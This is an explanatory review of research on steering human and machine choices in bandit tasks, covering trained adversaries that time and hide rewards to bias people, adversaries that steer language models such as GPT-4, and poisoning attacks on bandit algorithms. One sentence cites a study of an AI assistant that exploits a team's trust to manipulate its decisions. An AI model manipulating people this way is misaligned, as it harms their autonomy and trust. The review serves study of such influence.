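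A milder version of the circle arises without any designer. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids even cold ones. They used it to explain caution and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to character or culture. As with the Q-learner described earlier, an estimate that is too low tends to persist because the learner avoids the option, whereas the learner keeps choosing an option it overestimates and so discovers the mistake.

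Suppose an option pays 25% of the time, and many people try it once. The quarter who win try it three more times and end up with an average estimate of about 44%, because their first win still counts. The other three quarters get nothing and never return, so their estimate stays at zero. The average estimate across the whole group is about 11%, less than half the true value.

Few people in a bandit task give up an option completely after one miss, but Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the error remains if they merely choose it less often. If the unlucky people in the same example try the option once more instead of abandoning it, their average estimate rises to 12.5% and the group's to about 20%, still below the true 25%. Denrell also showed that most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability underestimate an option in this way, so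 the error comes from which outcomes people see and doesn't require bad reasoning.

On its own, the hot stove effect favours neither side across a large group. Some people have bad luck with black and others with white, so their leanings cancel. A designer can bias the group towards one side by making the other give fewer rewards early on. Unlike an ordinary slot machine, RaCaS also moves the neglected side's rewards to trials when the person is likely to choose the other side.

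### How long a first impression lasts

If early disappointment matters this much, the first click on each side should matter most. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein tested this in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, using more than 200,000 choices by 200 students. The students chose between two unmarked buttons in blocks of 100 trials and saw only what the chosen button paid. One button always paid the same medium sum. The other, risky button paid either a high or a low sum at random, with an average about equal to the medium sum.

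The payoff from a student's first risky click was random, so any later difference between students who got a high payoff and those who got a low one must come from that one outcome. Students chose the risky button on 47% of the remaining trials after a high first payoff, compared with 31% after a low one. The two groups still differed at trial 100.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't predict this, even though it includes the hot stove effect. When Shteingart and colleagues fitted it to each student and ran the simulation, both simulated groups chose the risky button 40% of the time, and any difference between them had vanished by trial 13. The match was much better when they changed only how learning starts, so that the first outcome from each option becomes its estimate (a learning rate α of 1) and the usual rule applies afterwards. The simulated groups then chose the risky button 47% and 32% of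 the time, almost exactly as the students had.

This suggests that designers could influence choices by rewarding the target on trials 1 and 2 and withholding the other side's rewards on those trials. In 84% of blocks, students chose a different button on the second trial than on the first, so most people would get a win on their first click on the target and a miss on their first click on the other side. This would use two of the 25 rewards.

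RaCaS does the reverse with the target, because its pattern leaves the first click on the target unrewarded. If first impressions work the same way when every reward is one cent, RaCaS won without one of the strongest known advantages. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard 69.8% as a lower bound on what their approach could achieve, since they chose several settings arbitrarily and the program often left some of the target's rewards until the last few trials. The unrewarded first click is another reason to think a better program could exceed that figure on the same task.

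Early preferences can also survive when the other option is better. *How first impressions can trap us into making suboptimal decisions* (Dolan, 2024) describes two experiments by Chris Harris of Utrecht University and his colleagues, each with 100 people who drew coloured balls from two bags. In an opening phase, the experimenters showed one bag more often than the other, so people saw it win more times in total even though it won a smaller share of its draws. In the first experiment, this familiar bag won on 75% of draws and the other on 80%. People kept preferring the familiar bag through 83 free choices.

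In the second experiment the gap was wider, at 67% against 80%. People eventually learned which bag was better, but very slowly, which surprised Harris. In both experiments, the people who kept choosing the familiar bag were those who had come to believe in it during the opening phase. People who hadn't formed that belief adjusted more easily. A preference that a designer creates in the first 20 trials could therefore survive if the target is slightly less rewarding, though a large disadvantage would gradually undo it.

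Repetition may strengthen the circle further. SciTechDaily's *Psychologists find past actions influence decisions more than previously thought* reports experiments by Ben Wagner, Benedikt Wolf and Stefan Kiebel (2025), in which people preferred the options they had chosen more often and rated them as better. If this effect applies here, each click on the target makes it slightly more appealing, whether or not the click is rewarded.

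### What was attractive about the pattern?

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that regularity itself attracts people. Their result also fits several other explanations, and the experiment had no condition that could tell the explanations apart. People may enjoy being able to predict what will happen next. A regular pattern may also give them a sense of control, since the rewards seem to come because they clicked in the right way. A correct prediction may act as a small reward of its own. People who dislike uncertainty may have preferred the less uncertain side. The researchers list all four of these possibilities and say they can't choose between them.

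Plain reward learning is harder to rule out than the team's conclusion implies. Under RaCaS, rewards on the target depend on an unbroken run of clicks. Between trials 41 and 60, someone who stays on the target earns a reward on every fifth click, while someone who alternates between the sides never completes a run and earns nothing from the pattern. Leaving the target therefore means missing rewards, at least until the program has to release its leftover rewards near the end. A person who cared only about money, not patterns, would still have some reason to stay. By the middle of the session, she would also have seen a larger share of clicks rewarded on the target than on the other side.

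Click speed suggests that participants did more than compare payoffs. They clicked faster when choosing the target than when choosing the other side, and the difference was related to how biased they were. The team interprets this as a sign that people drawn to the pattern had stopped exploring. It could equally reflect habit, since people tend to be quick at whatever they do most.

To separate these explanations, the team suggests varying how regular the rewards are, and asking participants how much control they felt and whether they could reproduce the pattern. Another useful comparison would change only the regularity of RaCaS, by making the number of clicks needed for each reward vary unpredictably. The target would still be rewarded equally often, and straying would carry the same penalty. If the bias fell well below 70%, regularity would explain the stronger bias under RaCaS. If it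 stayed the same, the run of clicks and the hidden rewards would be enough to explain the result. The second outcome is quite possible, since variable-ratio schedules keep pigeons pecking most steadily.

### Did a model win, or an idea?

The organisers and the RaCaS team published their results in the same journal in May 2025 and drew opposite lessons. Loewenstein says in the press release that models of learning can be used to influence behaviour "reliably and efficiently", much as engineers use mathematics to build bridges. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues write that an intuitive, qualitative idea beat every other entry, and that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete.

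The two teams' claims are mostly about different tracks. The CATIE schedule won the static track, while RaCaS won the dynamic track and had the higher average of the two. The press release calls the CATIE schedule the most effective without mentioning the tracks, so a reader could easily think it beat RaCaS.

Accounts of the static track seem to conflict. According to the press release, CATIE significantly outperformed intuition, while *Behind RaCaS* reports no significant difference between the winner and the team's own intuitive list. Both can be true if the organisers compared CATIE with the intuitive entries as a group. The best intuitive list, only about one point behind the winner, would then be an exception. One point is a small gain from a computer search with a sophisticated model, which suggests that a few sound rules of thumb can achieve most of the influence possible with a fixed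 list.

But RaCaS's victory is weak evidence against models, because RaCaS could respond to the learner, unlike the static entries. In the simulations, adaptive schedules beat static ones by six points when both used the same model. RaCaS beat the CATIE list by about five, so its whole lead could come from being adaptive rather than from its designers' intuition. The designers also adjusted the program repeatedly after trying it out on colleagues, which is an informal version of tuning a model to data.

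The two teams agree on the point with the strongest evidence, that people look for patterns in sequences of outcomes. Schedules optimised for Q-learning lost to those optimised for CATIE, a model that differs by including this pattern-seeking. The RaCaS team started from the same observation, which they made while watching colleagues in a lab. CATIE predicts that a person facing RaCaS would notice that a reward reliably follows a certain number of misses, and would keep clicking to collect it. The obvious next test is to compare RaCaS with an adaptive program optimised for CATIE, using people from the same pool.

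## How does a program trained to steer people do it?

RaCaS got its tactics from two researchers who watched their colleagues play. Dezfouli and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a program can find such tactics by itself. They trained the program against a model that imitates human players until it could push the model's choices toward a goal, and then ran it on real people. They call the program an adversary, even when its goal is friendly.

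Of the three tasks used to test the method, only the bandit task measures how much the timing of rewards can influence choices under an equal budget. In the other two, a test of self-control and a game of trust, the adversary controls different things.

### Building the adversary

The method starts with a learner model whose rules nobody writes by hand. Dezfouli and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a small set of numbers as its memory. After each trial, the network takes in the person's choice and the resulting reward, updates those numbers, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

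Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss:

L = −Σ log π(a)

Here a is the choice a person made, π(a) is the probability the network gave it, and the sum covers every trial of every person. A choice that the network rated 90% likely adds 0.11 to the loss, while one it rated 10% likely adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. A network trained this way can learn patterns in people's choices that no one thought to write into a formula.

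The next step is to train the adversary, another network, without any people. It learns by trial and error against the learner model, which no longer changes. On each trial it can put a reward on the target, on the other side, on both or on neither. Its inputs are the learner model's memory and choice probabilities, the trial number, and the number of rewards it has already assigned to each side. It scores a point whenever the learner model chooses the target.

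A reward on trial 10 may still affect choices on trial 40, so the adversary can't judge a move by the next click alone. In the bandit task it uses deep Q-learning, a relative of the Q-learning rule described earlier. Its estimate Q(s, m) is the number of points still to come if it makes move m in situation s. In the simplest version, training pulls that estimate toward

p + max Q(s′, m′)

where p is the point it has just scored or missed, s′ is the situation on the next trial, and the maximum is over the four moves available there. Repeated many times, this passes credit for late clicks on the target back to the early rewards that helped cause them.

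The task enforces the budget. Once a side has had 25 rewards, it gets no more. If a side has ten rewards left to give out and ten trials remain, it gets one on every trial. So the adversary can postpone the other side's rewards but can't avoid them.

Training the program on people would have been too slow and expensive. To choose the final bandit adversary, the team compared 18 combinations of training settings at nine stages of training, running each candidate through 2,000 simulated sessions. This selection alone took 324,000 sessions, which would have cost over $200,000 with human participants, at about 65 cents per session.

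In the last step, a real person makes the choices. The learner model only updates its memory with each click and outcome, and the adversary uses that memory to decide the next rewards.

This is a closed-loop adversary, because its actions depend on the person's choices. An open-loop adversary learns from its score during training but never receives the choices themselves, so it must find a sequence that works on people in general. Closed-loop and open-loop adversaries correspond roughly to the adaptive and static schedules of earlier sections. An open-loop adversary may include some randomness, though, so two people can get different sequences even though neither sequence responds to their choices.

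### The bandit result

The team began with simulated Q-learners so they could check the method against a known rule. They fitted a learner model to the choices of 1,000 Q-learners and trained an adversary on it. The adversary produced a bias of 73.4% in the Q-learners themselves. Dan and Loewenstein's adaptive schedule, which relied on full knowledge of the rule, had produced 70%, so a designer with enough examples of a learner's choices doesn't seem to need to know the rule.

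To test the adversary on people, the team first fitted the learner model to 484 participants from Dan and Loewenstein's published data. They then ran the adversary on 157 new people from Mechanical Turk, who chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% in simulation. The shift from an even split was therefore 20 points, about three quarters of the 26.4 points predicted by the simulation.

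The result is almost identical to the 69.8% of RaCaS, which used no learner model. The two programs were never tested on the same group, so the match may be partly luck, but it gives no sign that machine training works better than good intuition. *Learning to Lie* makes a similar comparison for an AI assistant that exploits a team's trust to manipulate its decisions. The assistant could harm the team effectively with either a model of trust drawn from earlier literature or one learned from data.

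### Hiding rewards in plain sight

The team studied the adversary's strategy by watching it play against the learner model fitted to people. The adversary put the target's rewards on trials when the model was likely to choose the target, and the other side's rewards on trials when the model was unlikely to choose that side.

In one session, the adversary started by rewarding the target on trial after trial. Once the model had settled on the target, the adversary began to "burn" the other side's rewards, assigning them to trials on which the model would probably miss them. Waiting limited how much these rewards would draw the model away from the target. Suppose, as in the earlier Q-learning example, that finding a reward on the other side lowers the chance of choosing the target next by 24 percentage points. The average drop is then 12 points if the model has a 50% chance of finding the reward,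 but only about five if the chance is 20%.

After the opening run, the adversary rewarded the target less often, which saved some rewards for later and hardly changed the model's choices. If the model switched to the alternative, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often until the model switched back. Hochman and Erev's experiments suggested that rewarding the target less often would backfire when the alternative is equally good. But the adversary was hiding the alternative's rewards, so the alternative looked worse to the model.

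In another session, the simulated player tended to alternate, usually returning to the target after an unrewarded click on the other side. The adversary responded by putting a reward on the other side immediately after each such click. A player who returns to the target four times in five misses four fifths of these rewards, and her last memory of the other side is of an unrewarded click.

These are interpretations of individual simulated sessions. The team didn't remove the tactics one at a time to see how much each contributed, so the study doesn't show whether the early rewards or the hidden ones contributed more.

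### An adversary for each kind of learner

Against Q-learners, the adversary instead gave the target only a few rewards in the first half of the session. These were enough to keep the chance of a target choice at 70–80%, because the other side had given no rewards. Toward the end, the adversary used up the other side's rewards on trials where the learner was still more likely to choose the target, and it rewarded the target more often to offset any that the learner found.

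Dezfouli and colleagues then swapped the adversaries. All the figures below come from simulations against learner models:

| Adversary trained against | Bias in the Q-learner model | Bias in the human model |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Against each kind of learner, the adversary trained on the other kind did 18 to 19 points worse than the one trained for it. Against Q-learners, the adversary trained on people got 5.2 points above 50%, compared with 23.8 for the one trained on Q-learners. Against people, the adversary trained on Q-learners got 8.1 points above 50%, compared with 26.4 for the one trained on people. So only a fifth to a third of the influence carried over, a loss like the one Dan and Loewenstein saw when they optimised schedules for the wrong model. Both adversaries had learned to place the non-target option's rewards where the learner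 was unlikely to collect them, but they differed in when they placed them. For example, placing a reward on that option right after the learner has tried it and got nothing relies on a habit of switching after a miss, which a plain Q-learner doesn't have.

### Changing only the order of events

In the go/no-go task, a person pressed the space bar when a "go" shape appeared and held back when a "no-go" shape appeared. Of the 350 trials, 35 (10%) were no-go. The adversary couldn't control rewards or change these numbers. It decided only where the no-go trials came in the sequence, and it scored by causing errors.

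This adversary was open-loop, meaning that it did not adapt to a person's responses during the session. The team fitted its learner model to data from 770 people who had seen the no-go trials in random order. Another 139 people then saw the trials in the adversary's order and made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under the random order. That is 23% more, but only about two more errors in a session of 350 trials.

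In the random sessions, people had made mistakes on no-go trials more often as time went on, so the adversary placed more of those trials toward the end. It still spread them over the whole session, since a burst of no-go shapes would probably have made people more alert.

The analysis included only people with fewer than 32 errors, a cutoff that the team took from the 75th percentile of performance. Someone who pressed the bar on every trial would make exactly 35 errors, so the rule removes people who weren't trying. It would also remove anyone whom the adversary had pushed past 31 errors, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the team collected the random sessions first and the adversarial ones afterwards, without assigning people to one or the other by chance. Some of a two-error difference could come from who happened to sign up. (*Attractor Inversion*,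 which a later section covers, looks for traces of steering in both this task and the bandit.)

### One learner model, opposite goals

In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person, the investor, receives 20 units and decides how many to give a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee sends back a share. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. People earned one cent for each unit they ended up with.

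The team first had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random, and fitted the learner model to their investments. People generally invested more after a larger repayment. The team then trained two adversaries on this model and scored each differently.

The selfish adversary's score was the number of units it kept. Against 209 people, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested only about a fifth of their units in the early rounds, it returned as much as 75% to encourage them to invest more. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it earned an average of 273 units from people, compared with zero if nobody had invested.

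The fair adversary played 155 people and received its score only after the last round, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' totals. What this requires in a single round is easy to work out. If the investor hands over x units and gets back a share r of the tripled sum, the investor ends the round with 20 − x + 3xr and the trustee with 3x(1 − r). The two are equal when

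r = (4x − 20) / 6x

If the investment is 10, repaying one third leaves each player with 20. If it is 20, repaying half leaves each with 30. If it is below 5, r is negative, so the investor comes out ahead even if the trustee repays nothing. The fair adversary therefore also depended on people's trust, and when investments were very low, it made large early repayments to raise them. It left a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish adversary or the random trustee.

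The trust game shows most clearly that the method has no built-in purpose, because the team changed only the score. It is weaker evidence about influence through timing. The trustee didn't have to repay a fixed total, so its repayments changed how much investing was worth, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that incentive from the effect of the order in which repayments arrived.

### When the model leaves familiar ground

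A news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him calling the implications "potentially quite staggering." But each experiment was a short online task for small payments, and none tested whether people's choices stayed different afterwards. With a cent at stake per click and equal rewards for both options, people in the bandit task also had little reason to resist or to wonder what was going on.

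The team fitted the learner model to people in ordinary sessions, then used it to predict people facing an adversary. But an adversary has a strong incentive to create histories that are rare in those sessions, such as a long run of rewards followed by a carefully timed period without any. The model's predictions for these histories may be poor, a problem known as extrapolation error.

These errors won't simply cancel out. If the model underestimates the influence of one unusual sequence of rewards and overestimates that of another, training will steer the adversary toward the second. Simulated results should therefore tend to exceed real ones, as the 76.4% did. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from differences between the people they trained on and the people they tested, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. The Q-learner test is still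 informative. The model predicted 73.8% and the true figure was 73.4%, perhaps because a Q-learner follows the same simple rule in strange situations as in ordinary ones.

Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit the problem by keeping the networks small, because a small network has less capacity to make odd predictions about cases missing from its data. They considered only 3 to 10 memory cells and used 10 for people in the bandit task and 3 for the trust game. They also proposed repeatedly running the adversary on people, adding their choices to the data and refitting the learner model. They expected this would often settle on the desired behaviour but didn't try it.

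Learner models have become very accurate in ordinary conditions. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compares recurrent networks with people whose data the networks had never seen. In 14 of 16 tasks, the largest gap between the predicted and actual response rates was at most 6 percentage points. A designer could start from a better learner model today than in 2020, but the model may be less accurate in sessions that an adversary has arranged.

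People may also adapt to being steered. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people share simulated roads with an autonomous car that tried to slow them down. The car chose its moves using a fixed model of how drivers respond. It succeeded at first, but over 36 encounters its influence shrank among both the 45 online participants and the 10 who drove in person. Some learned to ignore the car and others to anticipate it. Participants had practised beforehand until their scores reached expert level, so improving skill probably doesn't explain the change.

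A car that cuts in is much easier to notice than a reward on the side you didn't click, so people might take longer to adapt in a bandit task, or never adapt. Still, Dezfouli and colleagues' learner model has the same weakness. It can represent how people change during an ordinary session, because its training data include that, but not how they change after several sessions with an adversary.

### Language models are easier to steer

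Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure on four language models. They told each model that it was a space explorer choosing between planets X and Y in search of gold coins, and gave it the results of its earlier trips. They kept the 100 trials and the 25 rewards per side, fitted a separate learner model to each language model, and trained an adversary to make it choose planet X:

| Language model | Chose X before | Chose X with the adversary |
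|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The averages for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 before steering are misleading, because in each session these models spent nearly all their trips on a single planet. They tended to stay with whichever planet first gave them gold. After a trip without gold, people switched about 40 percentage points more often than GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 or DeepSeek-V3 did. The adversary only had to steer the model's choices in the opening trials, after which it could use up planet Y's rewards with almost no risk.

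GPT-3.5 was the exception, switching after rewards about as often as people do. After misses, its switching rate was much closer to people's than the other models' rates were. Its adversary got 68%, close to the 70% Dezfouli and colleagues got from people. When planet X's rewards ran out, GPT-3.5 started trying the alternative. A habit of checking the alternative seems to limit this kind of influence on both people and programs.

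The ranking reversed in the trust game. The selfish adversary took 377 units from GPT-3.5, more than it took from people, because GPT-3.5 kept investing when it got little back. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so cautiously that they finished with more than their adversaries. A learner that is easy to steer in one task may therefore be hard to exploit in another.

Zhang and colleagues took their human figures from the earlier data, so their study isn't a second test of people. Dezfouli and colleagues had compared their bandit result with an assumed baseline of 50%, which would be too low if people already preferred the target's side. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant preference for either option in the earlier human data.

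### Steering for the person's benefit

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used the same steps to make groups of people richer. Four players depend on a shared pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager divides some of the pool among them, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%. Players who keep everything do well for a round or two, and then the pool runs dry. (The same approach appears in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, where the program's goal was to win the players' votes.)

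The team fitted recurrent networks to human games, trained a manager against these virtual players, and scored it by the total that the players kept. In new groups of real people, players kept about 150% more than under the best of three simple sharing rules. The manager typically cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. Like the trustee, it changed how much people's choices paid as well as when those choices paid.

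Koster and colleagues also carried out the refitting that Dezfouli and colleagues had only proposed. They added data from 453 groups, including some that had played under the trained manager, and trained a new manager on the updated virtual players. When groups played three games in a row with the new manager, their earnings rose from the first game to the third. Its helpful steering grew stronger with experience, unlike the steering that worked against drivers, which faded. This may be because people go along with influence that benefits them, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to prove it.

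Players liked the manager less than a simpler rule that the researchers had derived from its behaviour and could explain. The rule was to reward those who give back and to share equally when the pool is almost full. Players judged it fairer and easier to understand, even though the refitted manager earned them more.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) describes a theoretical version of the same idea with one person instead of a group. A robot helps someone who is still learning which option gives the highest reward. She picks an option, the robot sees her pick and may play a different one, and she sees the resulting reward. The robot never sees the rewards and has to infer them from her picks. Like an adversary, it decides which outcomes she experiences, but it tries to increase her total reward.

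The easiest people to help are sometimes poor learners. Someone who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss does badly on her own, because she abandons the best option every time it fails. But the robot can infer from her next choice whether the last one won, so it can apply the best available strategy as if it had seen every reward itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair fell 3.5 rewards short of always playing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without help. The predictable habits that an adversary uses to hide rewards from a learner can also help a robot find out what she has seen.

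A robot that tries to help a learner can leave it worse off if the robot has the wrong model of how it learns. Chan and colleagues simulated a learner that usually picks whichever option has given the best rewards so far and occasionally picks at random. The learner earned 2.1 more rewards with a robot that modelled it correctly than it would have alone, but 4.0 fewer with a robot that assumed it already knew the best option.

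## What does theory say about the most a designer could achieve?

The adversaries in the previous section found their tactics by trial and error, so another program might exceed the 70% bias they achieved. A proof can establish the true maximum, but only for a learner whose rule is known exactly, and the maximum varies widely between rules. For one very simple learner, no designer can achieve a bias much above 63%, while a standard learning algorithm with strong mathematical guarantees reaches 80% under a simple schedule.

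### Steering as a control problem

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats the manipulation of a learner as a problem in control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to steer machines. A system has a state x, a controller picks an input u, and a rule f produces the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Each step adds a cost, and the controller looks for the allowed inputs that give the lowest total cost. When the system is a program learning a bandit task, the state consists of how often the program has tried each option, the average reward from each, and its latest choice. The input is the amount by which the controller changes the next reward. In Zhu's example, the cost of a step is the square of that change, plus a penalty if the program chose any option other than the target.

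The equal-budget task fits the same frame. The state is what the learner has learned so far (for a Q-learner, its two estimates), together with the number of trials and rewards left. The input is how the designer places rewards on the next trial. The budget limits the inputs, and the designer loses one point for each click on the other side. People's choices are noisy, as the next section discusses, so for them f would give probabilities over next states rather than a single next state.

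Dynamic programming, the classic way to solve such a problem, works backwards from the last trial. The outcome of trial 100 can't affect any later choice, so the designer starts with trial 99. Take the Q-learner from the first section, with α = 0.5 and β = 2, and suppose its estimates are 0.25 for the target and 0 for the other side. Each side has one reward left.

| Placed on trial 99 | Left for trial 100 | Chance of choosing the target on trial 100 |
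|---|---|---|
| Target's reward | Other side's reward | 72% |
| Both | Neither | 63% |
| Neither | Both | 58% |
| Other side's reward | Target's reward | 49% |

The first row is best, 23 points above the worst. The designer repeats this for every state that could arise on trial 99, uses the answers to find the best move in every state on trial 98, and continues back to trial 1. A Q-learner's estimates can take so many values that the full calculation soon becomes impractical. Trained networks like those of Dezfouli and colleagues solve the same problem approximately. Zhu points out that this kind of training can work even when the controller doesn't know f, as long as it can try things out on the learner.

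Even a designer who knows the learner's rule perfectly may be unable to compute the best plan. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study learners that rarely choose an option whose total payoff has fallen well behind another's. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient program can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's. Their proof uses games in which planning well would also solve a problem about networks that is known to be hard, and the number of options in these games grows with the number of rounds. The result therefore does not rule out computing the best plan for a task with only two options.

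### A ceiling for one simple learner

A few lines of algebra are enough to calculate the most a designer could achieve against a simple enough learner. The calculation is original to this reference. Suppose a learner always stays on the same side after a reward and switches with probability q after a miss. As before, there are 100 trials and 25 rewards on each side.

Let T and O be the expected numbers of choices of the target and of the other side, and let R and S be the expected numbers of rewards the learner collects on each. The learner leaves a side only after a miss, so it leaves the target q(T − R) times on average, and the other side q(O − S) times. (A switch after trial 100 counts too.) It can't leave the target twice without leaving the other side in between, so the two numbers differ by at most one:

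q(T − R) ≤ q(O − S) + 1

The designer would like R to be as large as possible, which is 25, and S as small as possible, which is 0. Since O = 100 − T, the inequality becomes

T ≤ 62.5 + 1/(2q)

The ceiling is 63 if the learner switches after every miss (q = 1), 63.5 at q = 0.5, and 67.5 at q = 0.1, so it rises as the learner becomes less likely to switch. The ceiling applies to both static and adaptive schedules, because this learner responds to a miss in the same way whatever happened before.

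When q = 1, a designer can reach the ceiling by putting the target's rewards on trials 1–25 and the other side's on trials 2–26. If the learner's first click is on the target, it stays there through trial 26 and misses every reward on the other side. It then alternates between the two sides until the last trial, choosing the target 63 times in total. If its first click is on the other side, the total is 62.

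With q = 0.1, the designer can't quite reach the ceiling. A learner that starts on the target and collects all its rewards at once will choose the target about 65 times on average. One that starts on the other side will choose it about 60 times, even if the designer waits for it to reach the target. The average is roughly 62.5, much the same as with q = 1. The ceiling is higher for a reluctant learner mainly because one that happens to start on the target stays there longer. A learner that never switches spends the whole session on whichever side it tried first, so the designer has no influence on it.

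The same model shows what one reward is worth. When the learner collects a reward on the target with k trials still to come, the expected number of later target choices rises by

(1 − (1 − 2q)^k) / 2

At q = 0.1, a reward is worth 0.10 of a choice with one trial left, 0.34 with five left and 0.49 with twenty left. Earlier rewards are worth more, but the value levels off at half a choice, so a reward on trial 10 is worth hardly more than one on trial 60.

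Real people have exceeded this ceiling. To average 70%, the learner would need a q below about 7%. But people switched about 40 percentage points more often than three of the language models in the previous section, so their q must be at least about 40%. At that rate the ceiling is below 64%, so people must be using more than their last outcome. Someone who remembers that the target has often been rewarded will be less likely to switch after a miss there than after a miss on the other side, and a designer can use that difference.

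### The cost of steering bandit algorithms

Computer scientists have mostly studied how much a designer must alter the rewards to influence a learner's choices, which is a different limit. Their learners are bandit algorithms, programs that face the same kind of task when they decide, for instance, which news article or advertisement to show. The designer is an attacker who intercepts and alters the rewards.

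*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presented the first such attacks, against two popular algorithms. ε-greedy picks the option with the best average reward so far, except when it occasionally explores at random, usually less often over time. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is large for options it has seldom tried, so UCB keeps returning to them. The attacker leaves the target option's rewards alone and lowers the reward whenever the algorithm picks another option, until that option's average is safely below the target's.

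Over T rounds, this attack makes the algorithm choose the target nearly every time, with the share of exceptions shrinking toward zero as T grows. The total change to the rewards grows only like log T, which doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. The total stays small because the attacker changes a reward only when the algorithm picks another option, and the attack itself makes that rare. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a change on nearly every round. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack that aims for the same logarithmic growth without needing to know which algorithm it faces.

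How much an attacker must alter rewards depends on which alterations are allowed. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed that an attacker can manipulate UCB with even less alteration, about √log T, and that no attack on it can succeed with much less. Against ε-greedy, the amount must grow like log T. But Zuo's attacker can lower a reward without limit, so a few enormous punishments can keep UCB from choosing an option for a very long time. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, required every reward to stay between 0 and 1. They proved that UCB then tries each option at least log(T/2) times whatever the rewards are, so an attacker needs an amount of alteration that grows like log T. Their proof for two options applies only from about 13,000 rounds onward, so it does not cover a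 session of 100 clicks.

Better learners can be easier to control. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) gives an attack that works on any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Suppose regret grows like T^α, with α at least 1/2. If the target is never close to the worst possible option, the total amount by which the attacker must alter rewards also grows like T^α, so faster learners can be controlled with smaller changes. If the target may be as bad as possible, the total grows like T^((1+α)/2), and no attack that works without knowing the algorithm can improve on that rate. The attacker doesn't need to adapt to the learner's choices, because it can fix in advance the reward each choice will appear to give, except that it leaves the target's reward unchanged when that reward is good enough.

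The attacker in *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) has even less access. It can only add fake records before the algorithm starts, like a seller who buys five-star reviews before a product launch, and each record must be a valid rating. If the target is clearly better than the worst option, the number of fake records needed grows like log T. If the target is close to the worst possible option, the number grows like T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), where K is the number of options. About two thirds of the records must then rate the target highly, because low ratings for its rivals aren't enough. Real feedback gradually dilutes the fake praise, so a longer run needs more of it.

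The rates are easier to compare as numbers. These ignore constant factors, so only the growth along each row means anything:

| Attack | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, unlimited changes (Zuo) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| UCB, rewards between 0 and 1 (Rangi and colleagues) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Any algorithm with α = 1/2, worst possible target (Ma and Zhou) | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
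| UCB with two options, fake records only, near-worst target (Zeng and colleagues) | 45 | 1,230 | 30,200 |

Even the amounts in the bottom two rows shrink as a share of the rounds. But control with so little tampering isn't always possible in tasks where each choice also changes the situation the learner faces next. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a test for these tasks. If a task fails it, at least one good learning algorithm can resist every attack in which the amount of tampering is a vanishing share of the rounds.

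None of these attackers works under an equal budget. They win by making the target look better than it is, which is closer to lying about rewards than to timing them. Rangi and colleagues prove that a learner can recover its normal performance by checking about log T rewards against the truth, however much the attacker alters. Checking would not help in the budgeted task, because every reward the person sees is already true.

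### Regret and swap regret

A second body of theory asks what a learner can guarantee against any sequence of payoffs, including one that an opponent designs. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews it. The guarantees use two measures of how well a learner did, and a small example separates them. A learner chose option A on trials 1–3 and option B on trials 4–6. The table shows how many rewards each option carried:

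| Option | Trials 1–3 (learner chose A) | Trials 4–6 (learner chose B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The learner earned 2 from A and 2 from B, for a total of 4. Regret is the total that the best single option would have earned minus the learner's total. Always choosing A or always choosing C would have earned 4, so the regret is zero.

Swap regret is a finer comparison. For each option the learner used, it compares what the learner earned on those trials with the most that any single option would have earned on them. Replacing every A with C would have earned 3 instead of 2. No replacement for B would have helped. The best set of replacements earns 5, so the swap regret is 1.

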